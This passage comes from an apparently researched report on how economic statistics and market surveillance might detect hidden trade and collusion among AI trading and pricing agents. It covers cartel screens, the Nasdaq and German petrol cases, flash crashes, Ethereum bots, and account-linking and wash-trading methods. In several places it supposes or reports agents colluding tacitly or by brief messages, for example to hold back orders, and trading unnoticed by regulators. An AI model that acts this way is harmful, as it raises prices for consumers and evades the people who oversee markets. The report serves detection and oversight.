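| The data and forecasting firms' agents each sell the other an extra $1 million of services, which both firms use up | $2,640,000 | $500,000 |
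| The same two agents swap those services without payment | $640,000 | $500,000 |
| The bakeries' own agent makes the forecasts with $1,000 of computing | $501,000 | $500,000 |

In the second row, the agents' trade is three times as large as all the original sales, but GDP does not change. Gross output statistics would rise sharply because they add up all sales. In the third row, those statistics would rise only if the firms reported the swap. Statisticians are supposed to value barter at market prices, but they can do this only for barter they know about.

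The last row has no extra trade to find, because work done inside a firm has no price, but the industry figures still change. The data and forecasting firms lose all their business, and the bakeries' value added rises from $400,000 to $499,000, which looks like an improvement in their baking.

The accounts do put a value on some in-house work. The 2025 revision of the international standard counts data that a firm produces for its own use as investment, valued at the sum of its costs, according to *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026). As agents get cheaper, the same work therefore adds less to the accounts. A data set that once took $10,000 of staff time enters the accounts at $10 if an agent can make it with $10 of computing.

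### Dark output

The research firm SemiAnalysis thinks gaps like these could eventually hide most of what AI produces. Its *AI Dark Output* defines dark output as economic value that AI makes possible but that official statistics miss or badly distort. Some of it is work that people used to do for pay, and the rest is work that nobody would have paid for before, such as a literature review ahead of every meeting.

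One of its main examples is wrong. In it, a firm replaces a $10,000 personnel service with $10 of computing, and SemiAnalysis concludes that GDP has fallen by $9,990. As in the bakeries' case, GDP stays the same as long as the firm's own sales do, because the service provider loses $10,000 of value added while the AI company gains $10 and the firm gains $9,990. If the firm passes the saving on to its customers, GDP in current dollars falls, but so do prices.

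The argument is stronger when households are the buyers. Suppose the price of a simple will falls from $150 to 50 cents because an AI system can write it. The household spends $149.50 less, and statisticians should treat this as a fall in prices, not in output. To do so, they need to compare prices for the same service, but legal work has no natural unit. If lawyers keep only the complicated cases, a survey of their fees may even show prices rising. Free services are not counted at all, just as unpaid housework never has been. SemiAnalysis cites an official British estimate that household production is worth 63 per cent of measured GDP, so the national accounts can leave out a great deal of activity that everyone knows about.

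No one has yet estimated how much dark output exists. SemiAnalysis' figure of $1.5 trillion is the cost of labour in tasks that current AI could plausibly take over or assist, and SemiAnalysis warns against reading it as missing output. It also reports that jobs are declining and average wages rising in the occupations most exposed to AI. This would happen if firms were cutting their lowest-paid staff first, but also if a hiring slump hit junior staff hardest. Most dark output would be work that AI does for a person or a firm, with no second agent to trade with. Dark output shows how official statistics could miss a machine economy, but it is not evidence that one exists.

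### Counting the agents

In *The Invisible Economy*, Chopra (2025) proposes an "agentic census", public infrastructure that would identify agents, list what they can do and monitor how they use those skills. Researchers would feed the results into simulations of whole populations to see which jobs and towns AI will affect. A demonstration covering all 50 American states found that 116,000 workers in North Carolina could face pressure from automation.

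The proposal is meant for workforce planning and would be less useful for finding hidden trade. People can be counted because they have addresses and there is only one of each, but an operator can start a thousand copies of an agent in the morning and delete them by evening. Existing registries already show the problem. Two counts from early 2026 put the number of registered agents at about 80,000 and 89,000, and Hodge found that most participants in x402 do not declare who owns their agents. People hiding trade would have the least reason to register, unless identity rules required them to do so to get paid.

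A list of agents also doesn't record their trades. To measure those, statisticians would need something closer to a household spending survey. They could draw a random sample of registered agents from a census and ask the operators for complete transaction logs.

### Chips, electricity and money

Even if agents trade away from exchanges, people might still notice them, because agents need chips, electricity and money, and people track all three. SemiAnalysis says that the costs of AI are plainly visible even where the output is not. *The Agentic Economy* (2026) treats AI investment, the number of industrial robots and the electricity demand of data centres as signs that an agent economy is becoming possible.

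The argument works well for an economy that makes physical things, because nobody could overlook the mines, roads and factories in Alexander's scenario. It is much weaker for trade in information, where the value of a deal has little to do with the energy it uses.

Agents in a 100-megawatt data centre could use one megawatt for trade unnoticed if nobody would question a 1 per cent change in the centre's power use. One megawatt supplies 24 million watt-hours a day, enough for 2.4 million deals if two agents need 10 watt-hours of computing to reach each one. At Project Deal's average price of $20, those deals would be worth about $17.5 billion a year. At the average x402 payment of 26 cents, they would be worth about $230 million. The 10 watt-hours is an assumption, and long negotiations between large models could take far more. At 1,000 watt-hours per deal, the same megawatt would support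 deals worth about $175 million a year at Project Deal's average price.

Trade between agents may not cause an unexplained change in electricity use or AI spending. A data centre's customers already pay for the computing their agents use, and the electricity meter reads the same whether an agent is summarising emails or bargaining with another agent. Total spending on AI doesn't distinguish between these uses either. One per cent of the $250 billion that Korinek and McKelvey estimated for the American AI sector in 2025 is $2.5 billion, and their estimate depends on such strong assumptions that it could easily be wrong by more than that.

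Money is the best of the three meters if agents settle each deal separately in dollars or USDC, because every payment then leaves a record. But the amount of money agents hold is a poor guide to how much they trade. A $1 million balance supports $365 million of trade a year if it changes hands once a day, and $36.5 billion if it changes hands a hundred times a day. Agents that keep running tabs and settle only the difference need even less money, as the gift cards in Project Deal showed.

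Together, these meters could fail to register trade that uses a few billion dollars of computing a year and has a face value many times higher. If that trade kept growing faster than everything else, they would register it before long. If the agents' share of all computing doubled every year, it would rise from 1 per cent to 64 per cent in six years, and their operators would have to buy the chips from a handful of manufacturers.

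Small-scale trade can still do harm. Two trading agents could use a few short messages, costing less than a cent, to agree to hold back their orders. Their profit would depend on the size of the market they trade in.

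## Looking for collusion in prices, quotes and volumes

Competition authorities have long searched market data for human cartels. Their usual tool is a screen, a statistical test that flags data more typical of collusion than of competition. A screen reduces a record of prices, quotes, bids or quantities to a number, then compares that number with a threshold or with the same number for similar markets. Investigators use these flags to decide where to look. *On suspicious tracks* (2023), a study of cartels in railway construction, treats screening as the first step of a longer process.

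Most screens look for one of four signs, each of which also has ordinary causes.

| Sign | Statistic | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Unusually steady or similar prices | Standard deviation of prices divided by their average | Stable costs, or competition so close that everyone charges the same |
| Missing or clustered quotes | Share of quotes that fall on certain price steps | A preference for round numbers, or the market's trading rules |
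| A sudden break in margins | Size of the change at the likeliest date, relative to ordinary variation | New technology, a change in costs, or a competitor closing down |
| Prices that stop following costs | How far the price moves when costs rise by one unit | Fixed-price supply contracts, or poor data on costs |

Regulators also screen quantities. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid, 2026) reports that in wholesale electricity markets, they check whether generators are holding back capacity together, as well as whether prices have bunched or suddenly changed. But generators may also shut down at the same time to do maintenance while demand is low.

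### Steady prices

The usual measure of steadiness is the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation divided by the average. Suppose five firms bid $100,000, $104,000, $109,000, $115,000 and $122,000 for a contract. The average is $110,000, the standard deviation is about $8,700 and the coefficient is 8 per cent. If the firms agree that one will win with a bid of $120,000 while the others bid $121,000, $122,000, $123,000 and $124,000, the coefficient falls to 1.3 per cent. Colluding sellers may also keep prices steady over time, because the others may take a price change as a sign of cheating.

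Steady prices are a poor guide to collusion among software agents. Two pricing programs that have settled on the competitive price may keep charging it as long as costs and demand stay the same. Colluding agents' prices can also fluctuate. In *By Fair Means or Foul* (2024), agents that used neural networks earned more than the cartel benchmark on average while their prices oscillated. *Algorithmic Collusion under Observed Demand Shocks* (2025) found that Q-learning agents could keep colluding when demand changed, in some cases by charging less when demand was high, which an investigator might mistake for competition.

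In the Kyle market, forming a cartel cuts price variance by 29 per cent if price impact stays the same. But competition in a quieter market would produce the same data, so a variance screen could not distinguish the two.

### Prices and costs

To test whether prices follow costs, investigators can estimate

price = a + b × cost + error.

If the wholesale price of petrol rises by 10 cents and competing stations raise their prices by 9 cents, b is 0.9. If they raise them by only 2 cents, b is 0.2, which suggests that something other than cost determines the price. But stations that had bought their fuel in advance at a fixed price would produce the same result, and errors in the cost data also bias b towards zero. Shares have no production cost, so tests in financial markets have to use the asset's value instead, as in the test that compares order flow with an option's final payout.

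In auctions, investigators can also compare firms' bids. If firms are competing, one firm's bid should not help predict another's after allowing for costs, and firms with the same costs should bid alike. Imhof, Madies and Huber (2026), in *Swimming in Dark Water*, applied tests of this kind to a proven cartel of road builders in the Swiss canton of Ticino. Their data include 183 tenders that the cartel rigged between 1999 and 2005. The firms had a written agreement and met every week, but the tests mostly missed the collusion because the bids still followed costs. Imhof and colleagues estimate that the cartel raised prices by at least 45 per cent.

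Comparing the bids with engineers' estimates would not have exposed the cartel either, because the engineers had come to treat cartel prices as normal. The lowest bids were close to the estimates or above them while the cartel lasted, and fell to about 30 per cent below them after it collapsed. Any screen that uses past prices as its benchmark has the same weakness if the collusion began before the price records.

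### Missing quotes on Nasdaq

In the early 1990s, dealers on Nasdaq, an American stock market, quoted prices in eighths of a dollar, so the spread between the best buying and selling prices could be as small as 12.5 cents. *Why Do NASDAQ Market Makers Avoid Odd-Eighth Quotes?* (Christie and Schultz, 1994) compared 100 actively traded Nasdaq stocks with 100 on the New York Stock Exchange. In 70 of the Nasdaq stocks, including Apple Computer and Lotus Development, dealers almost never quoted a price ending in an odd eighth, such as 1/8 or 3/8.

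If dealers use only even eighths, the smallest possible spread is 25 cents. An investor who buys and then sells 1,000 shares therefore pays at least $250 for the spread instead of $125.

Christie and Schultz measured the share of quotes on odd eighths. If dealers used all the fractions equally often, half of their quotes would be odd, and a run of 20 independent quotes without an odd one would occur about once in a million. Chance could not explain the scarcity of odd eighths, and Christie and Schultz found that trading activity and other influences on spreads could not explain it either. They concluded that they could not reject tacit collusion.

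Newspapers reported the finding on 26 and 27 May 1994, months before the paper appeared in print. *Why Did NASDAQ Market Makers Stop Avoiding Odd-Eighth Quotes?* (Christie, Harris and Schultz, 1994) reports that dealers in Amgen, Cisco Systems and Microsoft sharply increased their use of odd eighths on 27 May, and that average spreads in those stocks fell by nearly half. The same happened with Apple on the next trading day. A fall in dealers' costs is unlikely to explain such a sudden change.

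Investors filed class-action lawsuits that summer, and the Justice Department and the SEC began investigations in 1995. *Did NASDAQ market makers successfully collude to increase spreads?* (Benston, 2007) recounts the findings. In recorded phone calls, traders apparently asked rivals to set particular prices or scolded them for "breaking the spread". The Justice Department also described a rule that dealers had to quote in even eighths if their own buying and selling prices were at least 75 cents apart. The dealers settled the class action for $925 million, and Nasdaq agreed to substantial changes in how it operated.

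The recordings are strong evidence that some dealers tried to keep spreads wide, but economists disagree about how far they succeeded. Barclay (1997), in *Bid-ask spreads and the avoidance of odd-eighth quotes on Nasdaq*, studied 472 stocks that had moved from Nasdaq to other exchanges. Spreads fell sharply for stocks that Nasdaq dealers had quoted in even eighths, but not for the rest, as we would expect if dealers had been overcharging. Benston extended the study to 1,044 stocks and objected that many of the rest already had the smallest possible spread, so their spreads could not fall. When those stocks and a few thinly traded ones with very wide spreads were excluded, the difference between the two groups disappeared. Barclay was a consultant to the investors who sued, and the dealers' association had hired Benston in 1995 to review the original research, although it did not fund his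 later paper.

Some explanations don't require an agreement. Kandel and Marx (1997), in *Nasdaq market structure and spread patterns*, showed that competition need not push spreads down to cost when prices can move only in fixed steps. Godek (1996), in *Why Nasdaq market makers avoid odd-eighth quotes*, attributed the pattern to preference trading, in which brokers send their orders to a favoured dealer who matches the best price on offer. A dealer then gains little by quoting a better price than everyone else.

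However, a lasting feature of the market, such as preference trading, does not easily explain sudden changes. *The initiation and withdrawal of odd-eighth quotes among Nasdaq stocks* (Christie and Schultz, 1999) covers 67 stocks in which dealers started using odd eighths and 58 in which they stopped. Dealers often switched within a day, and spreads changed dramatically at the same time.

Simaan, Weaver and Whitcomb (2003) found evidence consistent with Nasdaq dealers enforcing wide spreads. Nasdaq showed which dealer had posted each quote, so dealers could harass or refuse to trade with any rival that narrowed the spread. Dealers used odd-numbered price steps more often when they could post quotes anonymously through electronic networks.

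Trading agents that had learned to avoid certain prices could leave a similar gap in the quotes, but investigators would have no phone calls to use as evidence. They would have to rely on the statistics, which economists were still arguing about more than a decade after the Nasdaq investigations.

### A change in pricing at German petrol stations

The most detailed search for the effects of pricing software in a real market is a study of German petrol stations. According to trade publications, algorithmic pricing software became widely available in Germany in 2017, but there was no public list of the stations that used it. In *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024) therefore had to infer adoption from the stations' behaviour.

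German fuel stations must report every price change to a public database within a minute. A draft of the study (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2021) covers 16,027 stations from January 2016 to December 2018. The researchers calculated each station's margin by subtracting sales tax and the regional wholesale price from the pump price.

Clark and Ershov (2023), two of the researchers, describe the final method in an article of the same name. The team looked for sudden changes in four markers: how many times a day a station changed its price, how fast it reacted to competitors, and how strongly it responded to crude oil prices and to local weather. For each marker, a test goes through the weeks one by one and asks how much better two averages, one before that week and one after, fit the record than a single average does. In its simplest form, the test calculates

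F = (S₁ − S₂) / (S₂ / (n − 2)),

where S₁ and S₂ are the sums of squared errors with one average and with two, and n is the number of weeks. Suppose a station changes its price about 4 times a day for 10 weeks and about 9 times a day for the next 10. If S₂ is 18, then S₁ is 143 and F is 125. The week with the highest F is the likeliest date of a break.

Because a single marker can change for many reasons, the team counted a station as an adopter only if at least two markers had their most likely breaks within four weeks of each other. About 20 per cent of stations qualified, and most of the breaks came in the summer of 2017.

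Adopters may also differ from other stations in ways that affect margins, such as the quality of their managers. A brand's headquarters can subsidise the software for all its stations, whatever the conditions at any one of them, so the team used the share of a brand's stations that had adopted it to predict whether each station would. They then used that prediction to estimate the effect on margins. This method works only if headquarters did not change anything else about pricing at the same time.

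| Stations | Change in margins after adoption |
|---|---|
| Adopters on average | about +15% |
| Adopters without a local competitor | no significant change |
| Markets of two or three stations, all adopting | almost +40% |
| Markets of two or three stations, only some adopting | no increase |

In the 2021 draft, the researchers used three markers, counted about 30 per cent of stations as adopters and estimated an average increase of 9 per cent, so the estimate depends on how they identify adopters. They found an increase of 3.2 cents per litre, or €1.60 on a 50-litre tank, where both stations in a two-station market adopted.

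The results suggest that the software weakened competition, because stations without competitors should have gained too if it had only become better at predicting demand or costs. The draft also found that margins did not start to rise until about a year after both stations had adopted, which is consistent with the programs needing time to learn. In markets where every station adopted, stations became more likely to respond to a competitor's price cut by immediately cutting their own prices, but no more likely to follow an increase.

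These findings fit learned collusion but do not establish it. Competing stations also match price cuts to keep their customers, and Brown and MacKay show that faster pricing software can raise prices without collusion. *Learning to Charge More* (2025) points out that the German study could not observe what the algorithms had learned, and that high prices can last even if nobody punishes price cuts. What looks like retaliation may also not be a response to a price cut. In *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence* (2026), trained agents reacted this way to any unexpected price, even when the other agent had raised its price.

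Some stations that the researchers counted as adopters may not have used the software. A trade magazine reported in 2017 that German stations could buy a program from the Danish company a2i, but a2i told the researchers it had never been active in Germany.

*Pricing Algorithms* (Friberg, 2025) avoided this problem by using records of which algorithm each Swedish station used between 2021 and 2023. Stations that switched to AI changed their prices much more often than before, which supports one of the German markers. Their margins were somewhat lower on average, although they charged relatively more during the afternoon rush. Only a handful of Swedish stations used AI, so many of their competitors probably did not. In Germany, margins did not rise in small markets where only some stations had adopted AI, so the two studies may be compatible.

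A national average would have hidden most of the German effect. The draft's figures imply a normal margin of 8 to 9 cents per litre. A 15 per cent increase in margin at a fifth of all stations would raise the national average by only about a quarter of a cent, easy to miss among ordinary changes in costs and demand. The researchers could detect the effect because they had price records for each station.

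### Machine learning on known cartels

Any one statistic can miss a cartel, so researchers now calculate several, called screens, for each tender. They label the tenders that investigators have shown to be rigged and train a program to distinguish them from competitive ones. *Detecting bid-rigging coalitions in different countries and auction formats* (2021) used known cartels in Italy, Japan and Switzerland, and its programs correctly classified at least nine out of ten coalitions on average. Typical values of the screens differed between countries, so a threshold that works in one may not work in another. However, Idowu and colleagues cite work by Huber and others in which programs trained in one country still performed well elsewhere.

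The usual screens are weaker when some bidders stay out of the cartel. Suppose three firms agree to bid $120,000, $121,000 and $122,000, while two honest outsiders bid $105,000 and $135,000. The coefficient of variation is 8.8 per cent for all five bids, slightly higher than in the competitive example, but only 0.8 per cent for the three colluders. *A Machine Learning Approach for Flagging Incomplete Bid-rigging Cartels* (2020) therefore calculates screens for subgroups of bidders. But five bidders form ten groups of three, and the more groups an investigator checks, the more likely one is to look suspicious by chance.

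The cartels in this research consisted of firms run by people. Nobody has yet validated a screen for prices or quotes on learning agents in a real market, and there is no confirmed case to test one on. Proposed methods include a statistical test, in *Hypothesis Testing Approach to Detecting Collusion in Competitive Environments* (2020), and an audit of the data that pricing algorithms collect, in *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion* (Hartline, Long and Zhang, 2024).

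The closest thing to a validation is a simulation study, *Auditing Algorithmic Collusion from Strategy Graphs* (Eschenbaum and Meylahn, 2026), which tested several measures on 1,800 pairs of Q-learning agents that ranged from competitive to collusive. The two best measures had correlations of about 0.67 in absolute value with the agents' Δ. But calculating them required knowing what price each program would set in every possible situation, which a price record cannot show. Eschenbaum and Meylahn have not yet tested the measures on programs that firms use, and they do not treat a flag as a finding of collusion.

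### Why most flags could be wrong

Even an accurate screen can produce mostly false flags if collusion is rare. Suppose a supervisor screens 10,000 pairs of traders, of which 100 collude. If the screen catches 90 per cent of the colluding pairs and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the rest, it produces 90 correct flags and 495 false ones.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colluding pairs | 90 | 10 | 100 |
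| Other pairs | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |
| **Total** | **585** | **9,415** | **10,000** |

Only 90 of the 585 flags, or 15 per cent, are right. For half the flags to be right, the screen could wrongly flag at most 0.9 per cent of the innocent pairs. A screen that catches nine in ten known cartels can therefore still be wrong about most of the pairs it flags in a market where most traders compete.

Ten thousand pairs is also a small number, since a market with 142 traders contains 10,011. A market with 1,000 traders contains 499,500 pairs, and a screen that wrongly flagged 5 per cent of them would produce about 25,000 false positives.

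A second test would help if its errors were independent of the first test's. With the same error rates, it would keep 81 of the 90 colluding pairs and about 25 of the 495 others, so roughly three-quarters of the remaining flags would be right. Two screens that use the same prices are unlikely to be independent, because an unusually calm market could cause false flags in both. Evidence of another kind, such as links between the traders' accounts, would be more useful.

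Supervisors could also flag only behaviour that competitive traders would almost never produce. In *Screening Adaptive Cartels*, Ortner, Chassang and colleagues (2022) call a test safe if competitive firms are almost certain to pass it given enough data, whatever the economic conditions. They show that screening with such tests is better than not screening, and does not hurt competitive industries. Traders can adapt to a screen they know about, but adapting can reduce their profit.

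Tests designed not to flag honest competitors still miss some cartels. Such a test, if it uses only prices and order flow, would have to clear the two-trader cartel in the Kyle market, because honest competitors can produce the same data.

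## What order-level and account-level records reveal

Account-level records can distinguish the competitive Kyle market from the cartel, while prices and order flow cannot. An investigator who sees each account's orders can measure informed trading and noise trading separately. The variance of the two informed traders' combined orders is twice the variance of noise trading under competition, but only 1.125 times as large in the cartel. About 110 periods would be enough to tell these ratios apart at three standard errors, even if the investigator never learned what the asset was worth.

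The investigator would also have to know who owns the accounts, because a single informed trader that splits its orders evenly between two accounts looks just like the cartel.

In real markets, finer records have several times exposed machine activity that ordinary data left out.

### Small trades missing from the public record

Until December 2013, the public feed of completed American share trades left out all trades of fewer than 100 shares, known as odd lots. Most people assumed that odd lots came from small investors and carried little information before algorithms began cutting large orders into small pieces.

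O'Hara, Yao and Ye (2014) found in *What's Not There* that odd lots, trades of fewer than 100 shares, made up 24 per cent of trades in the median stock they studied and 60 per cent or more in some. According to the 2011 version of the study, Nasdaq gave them every trade on its own exchange in 120 stocks during 2008 and 2009, with a label showing whether a high-frequency trader was on either side. This record matched the public one for trades of 100 shares or more, so the trades missing from the public record were the odd lots.

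The proportion of trades missing from the data rose from about 14 per cent in January 2008 to about 20 per cent at the end of 2009. The proportion of volume missing rose only from 2.25 to about 4 per cent, so someone watching total volume would have missed very little. High-frequency traders were more likely than others to trade in odd lots. Expensive stocks had large gaps in their data. About a third of trades were missing for Google, where 100 shares could cost $50,000.

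These small trades accounted for 35 per cent of price discovery, the process by which trading moves a price towards what informed traders know. O'Hara and colleagues consider this consistent with informed traders using odd lots to avoid detection. Upson and Johnson (2017), in *Are Odd‐Lot Orders Informed?*, disagree. They found that about half of odd-lot trades were pieces of larger orders, because Nasdaq reports a trade at the size of the offer that was waiting in the order book. If someone orders 200 shares and the first offer is for 60, the record contains a 60-share trade even though the buyer was hiding nothing. Orders that really were for fewer than 100 shares were no better informed than larger ones. The trades were missing from public data whether or not anyone meant to conceal them, but their small size is weak evidence that anyone did.

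Bruno (2014) reports in *Odd lots* that the gap closed when a new SEC rule took effect on 9 December 2013. The exchanges already had the records before then.

### Races that leave one trade behind

Failed orders, which unlike odd lots never become trades, do not appear in the public record. *Quantifying the high-frequency trading “arms race”* (Aquilina, Budish and O’Neill, 2021) uses them to measure the races on the London Stock Exchange.

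Suppose a share is on offer at £10.00 when a jump in index futures makes it worth £10.01. Several fast traders try to buy at the old price while the trader who posted the offer tries to cancel it, and only the first of them succeeds.

The researchers had about 2.2 billion messages from 43 trading days in 2015, covering the 350 largest British shares. They counted a race when at least two users acted on the same share at the same price almost simultaneously, at least one of them was trying to trade, and some succeeded while others failed. The messages had to arrive within a window equal to the time the exchange took to answer the first message plus 29 microseconds, the fastest reaction the researchers observed from any trader. A message inside that window could not have been a response to the outcome of the first. With a typical answering time of 150 microseconds, the window was 179 microseconds,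 and the researchers capped it at 500.

An average share in the FTSE 100, the index of the largest companies, had 537 races a day, or about one a minute. The winner most often beat the first loser by 5 to 10 microseconds. For each share, races took up 0.043 seconds of the trading day and contained 22 per cent of the trading volume. That figure rose to 44 per cent when orders within 3 milliseconds of each other counted as simultaneous, so the estimate depends a good deal on the definition. Six firms won 82 per cent of the races. An average race was worth only about £2, but the prizes add up to an estimated total of roughly $5 billion a year in stock markets worldwide.

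If two accounts keep trading within the window that the timing rule uses to count races, they are probably reacting to the same signal and not to each other. They could still be colluding, because two agents could both have learned to hold back after the same signal, and neither would need to see the other's order first.

Message logs may be too coarse to capture the fastest trading. According to Global Trading's *Eurex denies getting swamped by “corrupted” messages as HFT dispute escalates*, the trading firm Mosaic claims that rivals on the derivatives exchange Eurex gain 3.2 nanoseconds by starting to send an order before receiving the news that would justify it. Eurex disputes Mosaic's claims and says the practice it permits is within its rules. If a trader abandons such a message halfway, an order log might not include it.

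### Price spikes too fast for people

*Financial black swans driven by ultrafast machine ecology* (Johnson, Zhao and colleagues, 2012) reports 18,520 moves in American share prices from 2006 to 2011 that were too quick for a person to react to. That is more than one per trading day. In each, the price changed at least ten times in a row in the same direction, by more than 0.8 per cent in total, within 1.5 seconds. A later version of the paper appeared in *Scientific Reports* in 2013.

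Anyone with precise timestamps could find these events in the public data, but a chart of closing prices would not show them. Researchers have since argued about what caused them.

Johnson and colleagues blamed crowding, in which many programs use the same strategy. In their model, each trader reacts to a pattern in the last m price moves, and there are 2^(m+1) different strategies to choose from. A program that must act within milliseconds can use only a short history. With m = 3 there are 16 strategies, so 1,000 programs would average about 60 per strategy and would often buy or sell in a block, coordinated without messages or collusion. With m = 10 there are 2,048 strategies, and such blocks would be rare.

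Golub, Keane and Poon (2012), in *High Frequency Trading and Mini Flash Crashes*, blamed the crashes on trading rules. They studied 5,140 events from four volatile months and traced 68 per cent to intermarket sweep orders, which an exchange executes at once without checking for better prices elsewhere. American rules protected only the best quote on each exchange, so the rest of a large order could run through one exchange's order book while better prices remained on others. Johnson and colleagues had argued against a regulatory cause because rises and falls were about equally common. Sweep orders can push a price either way, so that argument counts only against rules aimed at falling prices.

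Braun, Fiegen and colleagues (2017), in *Impact and Recovery Process of Mini Flash Crashes*, also doubted that many programs were reacting to one another. In nearly 60 per cent of the 5,529 events they found in 2007 and 2008, a single order, which a person could have sent, moved the best quote by at least half a per cent. However, their timestamps were accurate only to the second, a serious limitation for events this short. Henrichs, Heckens and Guhr (2025), in *Ultrafast Extreme Events*, had finer data for 100 heavily traded stocks in 2014 and 2021. Spreads widened before the events began, and the largest price jumps tended to come with small trading volumes. Both findings suggest that order books had briefly emptied, though the paper does not exclude other causes.

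None of these studies had data showing who was trading. Aquilina, Eyles and colleagues (2018), in *How do participants behave during Flash events?*, used the British regulator's records, which name the firm behind each order. They examined 40 larger events from 2014 and 2015, some of which lasted several minutes. Large investment banks did most of the aggressive trading in the direction of the price move. High-frequency traders at first traded against the move, then with it, and also moved their offers to worse prices, which made the swing bigger. On average, the high-frequency traders made £2,200 per event, while the banks lost £633.

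Desagre, Laly and Petitjean (2025), in *Revisiting the trading activity of high-frequency trading firms around ultra-fast flash events*, found no evidence that high-frequency traders start these events, but found that they make them worse. Bellia, Christensen and colleagues (2020), in *High-Frequency Trading During Flash Crashes*, found that high-frequency traders used up liquidity when it was scarcest, even when the exchange was rewarding them for supplying it.

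The firm names were enough to answer much of the question, except where the firm was a bank. A bank may trade for itself, execute a client's order or let a client's software connect through its systems, and the British records did not distinguish between these cases.

### Bots bidding against each other on Ethereum

A public ledger is also missing records, because it keeps mainly the winning attempts to trade. *Flash Boys 2.0* (Daian, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2019) studied bots on Ethereum, a blockchain that can run programs, including exchanges. The bots looked for prices that did not match. For example, one trader might offer to sell a token for 2 ether, Ethereum's currency, while another offered to buy it for 3. Only the first bot to trade could collect the difference.

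At the time, operators called miners decided the order of transactions and favoured those that offered higher fees. If a bot saw a rival's bid among the waiting transactions, it could resend its own with a higher fee, and the rival could do the same. The network discarded each replaced bid, so most bids never reached the ledger. Daian and colleagues modified six computers on the network to save every version of a bid they received from suspected bots. The computers collected 708 million observations over nine months.

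In November 2018, somebody apparently typed a price ten times too high, and two bots competed for the trade in an auction, sending 42 and 43 bids within about 14 seconds. The winner collected 0.79 ether, worth about $267, and paid a fee of about $5. The ledger recorded only two transactions: the winning trade and the loser's failed attempt.

Across 138,948 trades, many of them uncontested, the bots' median profit was 65 per cent of revenue. Winners of contested auctions also kept more than half on average. Daian and colleagues suspected "uncoordinated cooperation", in which bots keep their bids low at the miners' expense without any agreement to do so. They built a model in which such cooperation is an equilibrium, and report that changes in the bots' bidding over time support the model's main features.

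The November auction shows why profits alone do not establish that the bots were cooperating. The winning trade used 113,265 units of computation, so a fee above roughly 6,975 gwei per unit (a gwei is a billionth of an ether) would have exceeded the prize. The winning bid was 134 gwei per unit, which was low because the auction happened to stop after five seconds. The bots kept bidding for several seconds after a miner had processed the trade, and their last bids were above 7,700 gwei, so they had been willing to bid away the whole prize. A stronger case for cooperation would have to draw on the pattern of bids, especially how a bot responds when a rival raises sharply.

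Daian and colleagues did not group accounts by owner, so they could not tell how many independent bidders there were. Their experiment would also be harder to repeat now. Research described by IACR (2023), an association of cryptographers, shows that such payments have moved from the public pool of waiting transactions to private channels, where a computer monitoring the pool would miss them.

### Finding linked accounts

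Investigators often have to infer which accounts belong together from the way they trade. A common approach is to count how often each pair of accounts trades in the same direction at the same time, calculate how likely that much overlap would be by chance, and join the pairs with improbably high overlap into groups.

Suppose 1,000 accounts trade over 100 periods, and each buys in 10 of them. Two unrelated accounts would buy in the same period once on average, since 10 × 10 / 100 = 1. If they choose their periods at random, the probability of exactly k shared periods is

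P(k) = C(10, k) × C(90, 10 − k) / C(100, 10),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. For five shared periods or more, this adds up to about 1 in 1,500. That would be striking for two accounts that an investigator already suspected. But hundreds of the 499,500 pairs among 1,000 accounts would reach five by luck.

| Shared buying periods | Chance for one unrelated pair | Expected among 499,500 unrelated pairs |
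|---|---|---|
| 5 or more | 1 in 1,500 | 335 |
| 6 or more | 1 in 31,000 | 16 |
| 7 or more | 1 in 1.2 million | 0.4 |
| 8 or more | 1 in 96 million | 0.005 |

The strictest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the acceptable risk of error by the number of pairs. To keep the risk of even one false link below 1 per cent, the probability that a pair would share so many periods by chance must be below 0.01 / 499,500, or about 1 in 50 million. Only pairs that share eight or more periods meet this threshold. A looser rule limits the share of links that are false. If 40 pairs share seven or more periods and chance alone would produce 0.4 such pairs, about 1 per cent of the links are probably false, which an investigator might accept.

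Suppose accounts A and B share nine periods, B and C share eight, A and C share seven, and D and E share eight. The strict rule links only accounts that share at least eight periods, so it doesn't link A and C directly. But both are linked to B, so the simplest form of clustering puts A, B and C in one group and D and E in another. This recovers links that narrowly missed the threshold, but one false link can also merge two unrelated groups. Investigators may therefore require every member of a group to have links to several others.

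In *Identification of clusters of investors from their real trading activity in a financial market* (2012), Tumminello, Lillo and colleagues applied a test of this kind to individual investors' trades in Nokia shares. They found many clusters whose members traded at nearly the same times and in the same direction. Synchronised trading doesn't prove common ownership, since the members could have been following the same adviser or news.

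News seriously distorts the basic test, which assumes that accounts pick their periods at random. Suppose that 10 of the 100 periods follow announcements, and every account makes five of its ten purchases in those. Two independent accounts now share 2.8 periods on average. Chance alone would produce about two pairs with eight or more shared periods, roughly 400 times as many as before. Investigators can correct for this by comparing each pair with random schedules that keep each account's number of purchases in news periods and in other periods. But they can correct only for news they know about. If two agents subscribe to the same private data feed, their trades will coincide at times when investigators see no news, and the accounts will look linked.

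### Estimating fake volume

The same records help identify wash trading, in which one owner, or several acting together, takes both sides of a trade to make a market look busy. Fake volume can look like a thriving machine economy, as the circular x402 payments did.

Some methods can detect signs of fake trades without account data. In *Crypto Wash Trading*, Cong, Li and colleagues (2023) tested trade sizes on 29 crypto exchanges. In many sets of numbers, about 30 per cent begin with 1 and fewer than 5 per cent with 9, and people favour round amounts. A program that invents trades may not reproduce either pattern. Trade sizes followed the expected patterns on regulated exchanges but not on many unregulated ones.

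The researchers estimated fake trading by using the regulated exchanges as a benchmark. Suppose honest markets have two trades of unrounded size for every trade of round size. An exchange that reports 100 round trades and 500 unrounded ones has 300 more unrounded trades than expected, so half of its 600 trades look fake. By this kind of calculation, wash trading averaged more than 70 per cent of reported volume on the unregulated exchanges. The method would wrongly count honest programs' trades as wash trades if those programs also avoided round numbers, and this error becomes more likely as agents replace people.

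Wallet-level records allow a more direct test. In *Network-Based Detection of Wash Trading*, Sirolly, Ma and colleagues (2025) studied Polymarket, a prediction market that records its trades on a blockchain. They looked for wallets that tended to close their positions quickly and traded mainly with other wallets that did the same. They attributed about a quarter of the market's historical volume to wash trading, a share that peaked at nearly 60 per cent in December 2024. Market-making bots that pass contracts back and forth could show the same pattern, so these figures are estimates rather than counts of proven cases.

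### One owner or many

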